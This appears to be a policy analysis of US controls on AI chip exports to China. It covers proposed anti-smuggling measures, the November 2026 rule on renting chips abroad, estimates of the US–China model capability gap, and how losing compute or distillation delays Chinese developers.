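In 2025 CNAS supported a White House request to raise the annual budget of BIS, the export-control bureau, from $191 million to $313 million. The extra $122 million is less than 5 per cent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. CNAS calculates that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.

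More inspectors would help only if they tested servers as well as counting them, since a dummy server can also have a serial number. An inspector could choose servers at random and have them run a calculation that only the right chips could finish in time. Few tests would be needed. If 50,000 of a buyer's 136,000 chips were missing, a random sample of ten would include at least one missing chip about 99 per cent of the time (1 − (86/136)^10). The buyer could claim that a missing chip was in transit or in another warehouse, so the inspector would need a deadline for seeing it.

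Inspections need the host country's cooperation, which Singapore gave in the Megaspeed case, and they are of little use once the chips are in China. But they are the hardest remedy for smugglers to plan around, because smugglers cannot know which servers an inspector will pick.

### Checks on resale

CNAS wants BIS to require a notification whenever a controlled chip leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries or changes owner. BIS could do this under its existing powers. Companies, including honest resellers, would have to keep more records. A smuggler could still lie, but the false notification would be evidence of a crime, and officials could compare it with the records of the server maker and the data centre.

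Simple plausibility checks might be even more valuable. The OBON order would have stood out to anyone who compared it with Thailand's data-centre capacity. The Commerce Department has since said it will require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for American-headquartered businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Licensing lets officials make such checks before the servers leave, but it also delays legitimate data centres.

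Jensen Huang's main objection is that Nvidia can't control the whole supply chain. According to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, a partial transcript from Decoding Fox News (2026), he told senators that Nvidia sells to computer makers, which sell to data centres and cloud companies, and that chips leak out along the way. This description is fair, but it supports a notification rule, since one company's checks cannot cover another company's sales.

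### Location verification

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message from a computer at a known location. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so that a different machine can't answer for it. The time the answer takes sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip time. A chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must therefore be within 500 kilometres of it. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds, and a smuggler could lengthen that time but not shorten it.

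The method needs software and a network of reference computers, so it should cost little per chip. It can't locate a chip that someone has disconnected from the internet, and a skilled attacker might extract the secret key. But missing responses would still be a useful warning. If thousands of one buyer's chips stopped responding, BIS would know to inspect that buyer.

Nvidia has opposed stronger built-in controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that backdoors and kill switches would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. Chinese regulators had just questioned the company about possible backdoors in the H20, so it also had reason to fear losing customers. The security objection is strong against a remote off switch but much weaker against a location check that only measures distance. Nvidia has since developed its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which Jensen Huang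 told the Senate would help detect smuggling. That makes it harder to argue that location checks are unworkable. But smugglers would avoid a voluntary tool, so the checks would have to be a condition of export.

### Whistleblower rewards

Large smuggling schemes involve brokers, accountants, drivers and warehouse workers, any of whom might report the others for enough money. CNAS proposes paying informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It estimates that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. An informant's share of a $200 million penalty would be $20 million to $60 million, far more than most of these people could earn from smuggling.

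The rewards would come out of penalties, so the programme would cost the government little. Its main weakness is that a shell company in Malaysia may have no money left to pay a penalty. The programme would therefore work best against server makers and other firms with American assets, which would also have a stronger reason to check their customers. Officials would have to sort through false tips, but the programme still looks like the best value of the remedies.

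### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms that can detect diversion. The House Select Committee on the CCP supports the bill partly because it would let officials choose the technology. Location verification is the obvious candidate. The department should exclude remote off switches, which would give hackers a target and give foreign customers a good reason to buy from other suppliers.

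The law would not affect chips already in China. But because developers keep replacing their chips, a rule on new exports would gradually cover most of the chips that matter. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of successfully lobbying against chip restrictions in last year's defence bill. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, wants export-control measures in the next one.

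### Chinese chips

Even perfect enforcement would leave China with its own chips. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the more powerful 910C. Together they equal about 700,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese designers add about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

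Chinese factories may have made few of the Huawei chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced nearly three million of the 910B's main component for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, and the components ended up with Huawei. A 910B needs one and a 910C needs two, so the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count would have needed about 1.9 million, all of which TSMC could in principle have supplied. The House committee also says that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip has found stockpiled foreign parts.

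China's own production is still limited, especially of the fast memory that AI chips need. The House committee cites an estimate that Chinese memory makers can supply enough for 275,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. That is about 211,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers brought in during 2025. Stockpiled memory could raise the figure. Chinese chips are also harder to use than their arithmetic speed suggests, because their makers have about a dozen incompatible sets of software. Of the 22 notable Chinese models that CNAS could check in 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

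### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics, including Nvidia, argue that the controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei and give it the money and customers to catch up. Some evidence supports this. The Chinese share of the chipmaking equipment used in China rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025. A developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may also keep using them after the controls end.

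Selling China more American chips would probably slow its switch to domestic ones only a little. China was building up its own chipmakers before the controls began, and it restricted H20 imports after Washington had allowed them again. Wei Shaojun, of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, says "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

Stopping smuggling would bring Huawei more customers, but Huawei is currently short of memory and manufacturing capacity, so its prices would rise before its output did. The higher profits could later pay for new factories. Chip controls therefore depend on the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory. If those fail, Huawei can turn the added demand into more chips much sooner.

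The SCALE Act, which the House committee supports, would adjust the limits on American chip exports to match what China can make at scale. This is sensible in principle, because banning a chip achieves little once a Chinese company can supply an equivalent, but officials would need to know how much China produces. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI's data imply that China had acquired 1.25 million Huawei chips since early 2024. Foreign components may explain much of the gap, and a limit that counted those components as Chinese production would allow larger American exports because of TSMC's past mistake.

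## Chips rented in other countries

A Chinese developer that cannot buy or smuggle enough Nvidia chips can rent them abroad. For example, it can sign a contract with a company that runs servers in Malaysia. Its engineers then log in from Beijing, upload their code and training data, and start the training run. The chips exchange huge amounts of data inside the building, but little has to travel to China until the engineers download the finished weights. Developers can also carry the training data in by hand. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives.

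The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. It also describes a project worth more than $2.5 billion in which Aolani Cloud was to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance. Aolani's hardware had previously been worth about $100 million.

### Why renting was legal

BIS did not treat renting out computing capacity as an export, so a data centre could rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could ship to it without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

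The rules for owning chips were different from those for renting them. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. It also told bona fide data-centre operators that they need not stop using such chips.

When a data centre buys 36,000 chips for one Chinese customer, renting differs little from owning. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) warns that the government has made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. Some operators who thought they were renting lawfully may therefore face a dispute.

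### How much Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Estimates therefore rely on chip sales and press reports.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (Cassia King, 22 May 2026) gives the widest range. King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million. Removing the chips that American frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through unidentified buyers reduces the total to about 9 million.

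That figure is the size of the rental market, so Chinese firms could reach it only by renting every available chip. King's lower figure, 670,000, is based on rentals reported by journalists, and she thinks it is probably close to the truth if the reports are accurate. It is plausible because it would take only 7 per cent of the market. The true number could be lower if some of the reported data centres were not yet running, or higher if some rentals went unreported.

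ChinaTalk also starts from known projects, gives each one a range of possible sizes, and applies a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. Its median estimate is 1,026,000, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty is a cluster involving ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The two estimates are fairly close, but they probably rely on many of the same reports. A single project can also change either estimate noticeably. Aolani's 36,000 chips are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, or 13 per cent of King's lower figure.

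King writes that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could be raising China's compute by more than 60 per cent. The percentage depends heavily on how much compute China has at home. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Rented compute would add 37 per cent to that total by King's lower estimate and 56 per cent by ChinaTalk's median estimate.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use these rented chips for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending signals over a distance. Latency makes it hard to combine distant sites in one run, but it does not stop an engineer in Beijing from training a model inside one large Malaysian data centre. A reader of the article suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger barrier.

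### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from Macau or from any country under a US arms embargo, including China. A sender who knows that chips are going to such a data centre needs a licence to export them, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. US export rules generally treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a sender cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking about this.

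The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758

DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, on chips that calculate about as fast as H100s. 758 of these chips could do the same training in about five months, so a Chinese company could still train a model like V3 without exceeding the threshold, but V3 is two years old. The Aolani project is more than 100 times the threshold.

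A company might try to stay under the limit by renting chips at several sites, so the rule adds together "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one. Unlinked sites are of little use for training a single large model. They would be adequate for serving customers, since each could run its own copy of the model, but a company that wanted 100,000 H100s would need more than 130 unlinked sites.

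The rule covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It still applies when an American chip is built into a foreign server, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

| Arrangement | Does the remote-access rule require a licence? |
|---|---|
| New chips for a foreign data centre that will rent a Chinese company more than the threshold | Yes, before shipment |
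| A foreign data centre that starts such a rental with chips it already has | Yes, for the owner, operator or other party making the transfer |
| Such a rental that began before the rule | Yes, within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) |
| A rental below the threshold | No |
| Commercial recommender systems | No |
| A rental inside the United States | Apparently not, because no chip is exported or transferred abroad |

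BIS treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore counts. Exporters, chip factories and data centres must also check for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. But the licence test depends on headquarters, so a start-up whose Chinese founders have moved the whole company to Singapore may not need a licence.

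The exemption for recommender systems could also be a loophole. These systems choose which products or videos to show people, and BIS does not think they pose the same security threat. Alibaba runs online shops and ByteDance owns TikTok, so both have good reasons to rent chips for recommendations, but they could use the same chips to train language models.

A separate part of the same rule adds a new licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-headquartered companies are exempt only if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The licence requirement is mainly a measure against smuggling, but it gives officials another chance to ask who a data centre's customers will be.

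The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so the administration can make the policy much stricter or looser without changing the text, for example as part of a trade deal with China.

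### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

BIS used its existing power over chips to restrict what people do with them. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but not the Senate, would let it regulate remote access itself and impose penalties (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that renting chips gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

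The new power would matter most inside the United States. A Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia without anything being exported, so the November rule apparently does not affect it. The title of the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), is therefore too optimistic. Before the rule, the committee had recommended restricting cloud providers in the United States as well as the use of exported chips. Both King and ChinaTalk include American data centres in their estimates, but neither gives the American share.

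The bill would also give BIS a stronger legal basis for controlling existing rentals. A Malaysian operator that keeps serving Alibaba with chips it installed last year does not obviously export or transfer anything. That may be why, under the rule, such operators face only "future export restrictions" if they fail to get a licence. BIS would still have to write the controls that the bill authorises.

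### A data centre in Johor

Rented chips should be much easier to police than smuggled ones. The 36,000 chips in the Aolani project would probably need more than 50 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. They also stay in one place, so inspectors can return. The customer pays regularly and has to keep logging in, and the operator can cut off its access within minutes. The operator will also want Nvidia's next generation of chips, which gives the US government influence over a company outside its jurisdiction.

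The difficulty is finding out who the customer is. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor run by the Malaysian group YTL. The arrangement would generally have been legal before November if Speedmatrix owned the chips and rented them to Alibaba, but the exporter would have needed a licence if the chips were really Alibaba's. The report alone doesn't establish whose they were.

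In an arrangement like this, the owner of the building knows how much power its tenant uses but may not know who the tenant's customers are. The company running the servers knows who pays it, but that customer may be a shell company or sublet the chips to someone else. The chip supplier may know only the first buyer. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" and computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so adding companies in the middle does not make a rental legal, though it makes it easier for everyone involved to claim they didn't know who was using the chips.

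Even an operator that knows its customer may not know what the chips are doing. Cloud companies generally promise not to read their customers' data, which makes the recommender exemption hard to check. Power use can give a clue, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, while showing products to shoppers takes more computing at some hours than others. But companies train recommender systems too, so a steady load would justify questioning the customer rather than cutting off access.

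American officials can't force a Malaysian company to open its records, so BIS also says it will consider import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower export-control status for host countries that tolerate evasion. These threats could produce cooperation quickly, but the penalties are heavy for a government that may be no better than American officials at identifying the customers.

### The first effects

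Malaysia plans to alert its data centres to firms on US blacklists, according to The Business Times. This is an easy first step, but it would miss many relevant customers because the rule covers all companies headquartered in China, not only blacklisted ones.

Asian data centres have started to look for American clients to replace Chinese demand. Those in the five listed countries have an extra reason to do so, because chips there for American companies can qualify for the exemption. At $7.19 per chip-hour, a data centre with 10,000 idle chips loses about $52 million in rent each month.

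The price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7 per cent in November, from $7.72 at the end of October, according to the Liquid Compute index. Prices would fall if Chinese tenants left, but also if new data centres opened. The licensing rule is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since landlords don't need a licence for existing tenants until February. If the rule lowers rents later, data-centre owners will lose money and other AI developers will pay less for computing.

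The harm to Chinese developers could be larger. According to The Business Times, Moonshot AI expects longer gaps between its major models if it loses access to overseas computing power, and the rule could further delay Z.AI's next flagship model, which is already late for other reasons.

### Dependence on rented chips

There is a serious argument for letting Chinese companies keep renting chips. Renting creates records of contracts and payments, and the operator can switch off a rented chip in a crisis, whereas the US government cannot switch off one that Alibaba owns in Hangzhou. Companies that can rent Nvidia chips also have less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's.

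Chip rentals can be monitored, but the US government seems not to have been monitoring them. As far as King knows, cloud companies do not tell the government how much they rent to Chinese firms. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but the requirement never took effect. ChinaTalk argues that the government needs this information even if it never blocks a rental.

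Cutting off a tenant can interrupt its current training run and delay later ones, but it can't take back a model the tenant has already downloaded. This still gives the United States considerable leverage if it is willing to use it, because a developer needs a new model every few months.

US policy on sales weakens the case for a strict limit on rentals. King cites reports that one Chinese customer may be licensed to buy up to 75,000 H200s, with about 100 times the computing power of the rental threshold, and keep them in China permanently. The January rule on those sales, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to screen remote users, but US officials would find this screening much harder to check in China than in Malaysia. Letting Chinese companies rent H200s abroad would make more sense than selling them the same chips. Blackwell chips are different because Chinese companies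 cannot legally buy them, so renting gives these companies better chips than they could otherwise legally get.

BIS could keep some of the benefits of renting by using its licences to refuse only some rentals. It could refuse rentals of Blackwell clusters large enough to train a frontier model, and allow smaller or older clusters if the operator reports its customers and their total use. Operators would accept this more readily than a complete ban, since they could keep some of their Chinese business by reporting it honestly.

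## What closing one channel does while others stay open

A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips can still train on answers from another company's models, hire experienced researchers and download open models. How far the loss sets the developer back depends on how much it relied on those chips and how well the other channels can replace them. The usual measure is the capability gap, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

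### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It measures the Chinese lag on each day as the time since the leading American model's score was last no higher than the current best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

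The same method gives a gap of about five months on 20 April 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. K2.6 scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's later table, a level the American frontier first passed on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. If K2.6 had scored two points higher, the gap would have been two and a half months, because the next American model clearly ahead of it came out in February. Two points is well within the margin of error, so a gap measured on any single day is approximate.

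CAISI uses records of which models solve which tasks to estimate task difficulty and model ability together. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 91 per cent. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall when it came out in June, but only about four months behind in hacking.

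Other measures give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent for October. These figures depend heavily on which tests are used, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show.

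| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best US model tested | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 74.5% | 83.0% | 8.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6% | 100% | 1.4 |

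CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train on its questions. An average that includes many easy tests, such as the mathematics one, makes any two good models look almost equal.

The gap also varies by skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found the model far behind the leading American models at hacking.

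By Raschka's more recent figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on 3 December. Three to six months seems a fair estimate of the gap between the models the two countries released in the second half of 2026. Even a gap of that size can mean a large difference in ability. The commentator scaling01 estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind can complete tasks only about a third as long.

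### Whether distillation is the main cause

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the US government wants support for measures against distillation and people close to Chinese companies would rather credit Chinese engineers.

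In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who has less at stake, says that distillation clearly helps but is probably not the primary factor, and that public information doesn't show how much it contributes. The known campaigns have grown since she testified in April. In September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). That is nearly seven times the number it had reported for the company in February.

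CNAS points out that China has few firms like the American company Scale AI, which sells training material written by experts, so Chinese developers may use distilled data instead. CNAS also argues that Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation did not pay off. This argument is weaker, because at a few million dollars the answers would be worth buying even for a modest benefit.

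There is also evidence of independent progress. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers who rejected the American accusations cited the model's technical innovations and a lack of evidence that Moonshot had used distillation to build it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, with about 5 per cent more compute than R1, released in January 2025, yet V3.2 scored about five points higher on Epoch AI's index. Most of that improvement must have come from better methods or data. Some of the data may have been distilled, so this doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that China's progress doesn't depend on compute alone.

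Toner's view seems the most reasonable. Distillation probably helps a lot with particular skills, such as programming, but a company needs a strong model of its own to benefit much.

### Why a steady lag does not settle it

Suppose one developer only copies. After each American release, it spends two months collecting the new model's answers and four months training on them, so it is always about six months behind. A second developer copies nothing and has methods as good as the leader's, but only a quarter of the compute. By the estimates used earlier for stolen ideas, growth in compute and better algorithms together make frontier training about fifteen times more powerful each year. The second developer is therefore ln 4 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.51 years behind, also about six months. An outsider who saw only the lag could not tell which developer was copying.

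China's actual shortage of compute is larger. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. By the same calculation, this sevenfold difference would put an otherwise equal developer nearly nine months behind, but Chinese models have recently been closer than that. Chips rented abroad, more efficient training and distillation could each explain why, and national totals are only a rough guide to how much compute any one company has.

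If the leader stopped releasing models, the imaginary copier would run out of new answers to learn from, while the imaginary independent developer would keep improving and eventually overtake the leader's last release. This hasn't been tested, because American companies have kept releasing better models.

Differences between skills are also ambiguous evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor hacking results. This is plausible, since American models often refuse such work and would give a distiller few examples to train on. But GLM-5.2, from another company accused of distillation, was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. CNAS points out a similar problem with Chinese models' good results in programming and weaker ones on abstract puzzles. Programming may be easier to distil, or Chinese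 companies may have put their limited resources into skills they can sell.

CNAS describes an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations: training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with distilled data and once without. The run without distilled data should use the best replacement data the developer could have made or bought, or the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of distillation. Outside analysts don't have the original model, the company's private data or the distilled answers. CNAS also expects the training runs to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A Chinese developer could run a smaller version cheaply, but it has little reason to publish the result.

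### How long it takes to make up lost compute

The effect of losing chips is easier to estimate. If a developer loses a share s of its compute, and better methods make each remaining chip r times as productive every year, then

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln r

If China lost all its smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly a third of its compute, it would have two thirds left and would need to train 1.5 times as efficiently to make up the loss. If training efficiency tripled every year, that gain would take ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.37 years, or about four and a half months.

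The threefold rate is rounded up from the earlier estimate of algorithmic progress, 2.8-fold a year. Using 2.8 gives 4.7 months. That estimate covers 2012 to 2023, and the pace may have changed since, so the table also includes lower and higher rates. Every row except the second uses ChinaTalk's count, which includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Compute lost | Delay if efficiency doubles each year | If it triples | If it grows fivefold |
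|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, 16% of the total | 3.0 months | 1.9 months | 1.3 months |
| Smuggled chips, a third of the total (Epoch AI) | 7.0 months | 4.4 months | 3.0 months |
| Rented chips, 36% of the total | 7.7 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Smuggled and rented chips, 52% of the total | 12.7 months | 8.0 months | 5.5 months |

At the threefold rate, losing both smuggled and rented chips causes a delay of 8.0 months, while the delays from losing each one alone add up to 6.8 months. The combined delay is longer because the second loss is a larger share of what remains after the first.

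American developers keep improving while China makes up its loss, so the delay would widen the gap and would not disappear once China had regained its old level. The formula leaves out several other things:

- Ending smuggling would not remove the chips already in China. The loss would build up over several years as those chips aged, whereas the loss of rented chips is immediate.
- China's remaining compute would probably keep growing. If it grew fivefold a year, the loss of a third would cost only 1.8 months.
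- Researchers also need chips to discover better methods. If the loss slowed the yearly gain from threefold to 2.5-fold, Chinese developers would fall another two months behind every year.
- A national average hides companies that depend on one source. A developer that rents nearly all its chips would lose far more than 36 per cent of its compute.

### Substitutes and complements

The formula also assumes that a developer can't replace lost chips with anything else. But distilled data can partly substitute for compute, because American servers do the computation that produces it.

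Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. It distils all the data it needs and spends all 100 units on training. Without distillation, it would have to spend 30 of those units making the data itself. The delays below assume that efficiency triples each year, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| What the developer loses | Compute left for training | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 70 | 3.9 months |
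| A third of its chips | 67 | 4.4 months |
| Both | 37 | 11.0 months |

Closing either channel alone delays the developer by about four months, but closing both delays it by 11. Controls on chips or distillation will therefore look weaker than they are while the other channel stays open. The effect of closing one channel depends on which others are open, which is another reason China's progress may have no clear "main cause."

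Once compute gets very scarce, though, more distilled data is of little use, because the developer can't train on it.

Two channels are complements when each makes the other more valuable. Stolen weights, for example, have little commercial value without chips to run them. Closing either channel removes much of the value of both, so a government can choose whichever is easier to close.

Weights and chips are also partly substitutes, because a thief needs only enough chips to run the stolen model, not the much larger number needed to train one. Tight chip controls therefore make a stolen model less profitable but give a developer short of training compute more reason to steal one.

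Releasing model weights openly can weaken controls on distillation. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has distilled a skill from an American model, others can freely distil it from that developer's model. American companies could block five of the six companies named in September and still achieve little if the sixth published its model's weights.

### Z.AI and Moonshot in November 2026

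A Reuters report of 26 November 2026, carried by The Business Times, describes the closest thing to a real test of closing two channels together. OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their defences against distillation in the preceding months, and the US rule on rented chips had taken effect on 19 November.

Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, according to the report, which cites two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The chip rule was only a week old, so it is very unlikely to have caused the delay. The same person expected the rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

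The report gives less evidence of an effect on Moonshot so far. A person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed its work, but did not say by how much. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Epoch AI's release dates support the six-month interval. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that schedule, K4 would be due in January 2027, and a 12-month interval would delay it to mid-2027.

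Moonshot plausibly depends on foreign chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that they were decisive for developing Kimi K3. At the threefold rate, an extra six months corresponds to losing about 42 per cent of a company's compute. If Moonshot rents most of its chips abroad, losing all of those would reduce its compute by more than that, so the forecast may be based on Moonshot finding some replacements.

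GLM-5.5 and K4 might have been late anyway, simply because of their size. Larger models take more compute to train and give engineers more to fix. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and K4 would be significantly larger than K3, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

All the insiders are anonymous, and several of the most important claims come from one person. Neither company confirmed the claims. People working on a late project may prefer to blame American restrictions. Most other articles about the delays repeat Reuters, so they add little independent support.

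Z.AI's own announcement suggests the opposite. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, a better design has made up for much of the lost compute, as the delay formula predicts. But Z.AI has an interest in making this claim, and a model with a quarter of the parameters doesn't necessarily take a quarter of the compute to train.

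Moonshot and Z.AI are already looking for substitutes. Constantin reports that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. Moonshot is also trying to rent more chips in Europe, where the November rule applies too, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. Chinese chips can replace only some of the lost compute, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

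If Moonshot's release interval did double, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so its average lag would grow by three months even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. The national gap would grow less if DeepSeek, Alibaba or Xiaomi released a better model in the meantime. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months, about three times Raschka's latest figure.

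Better evidence should come after 17 February 2027, when data centres will need licences to continue existing rentals above the threshold. Moonshot and Z.AI face the same safeguards against distillation, but Moonshot depends more on rented chips. If Moonshot's models fall much further behind schedule than Z.AI's, lost access to compute is a more likely cause than the safeguards.
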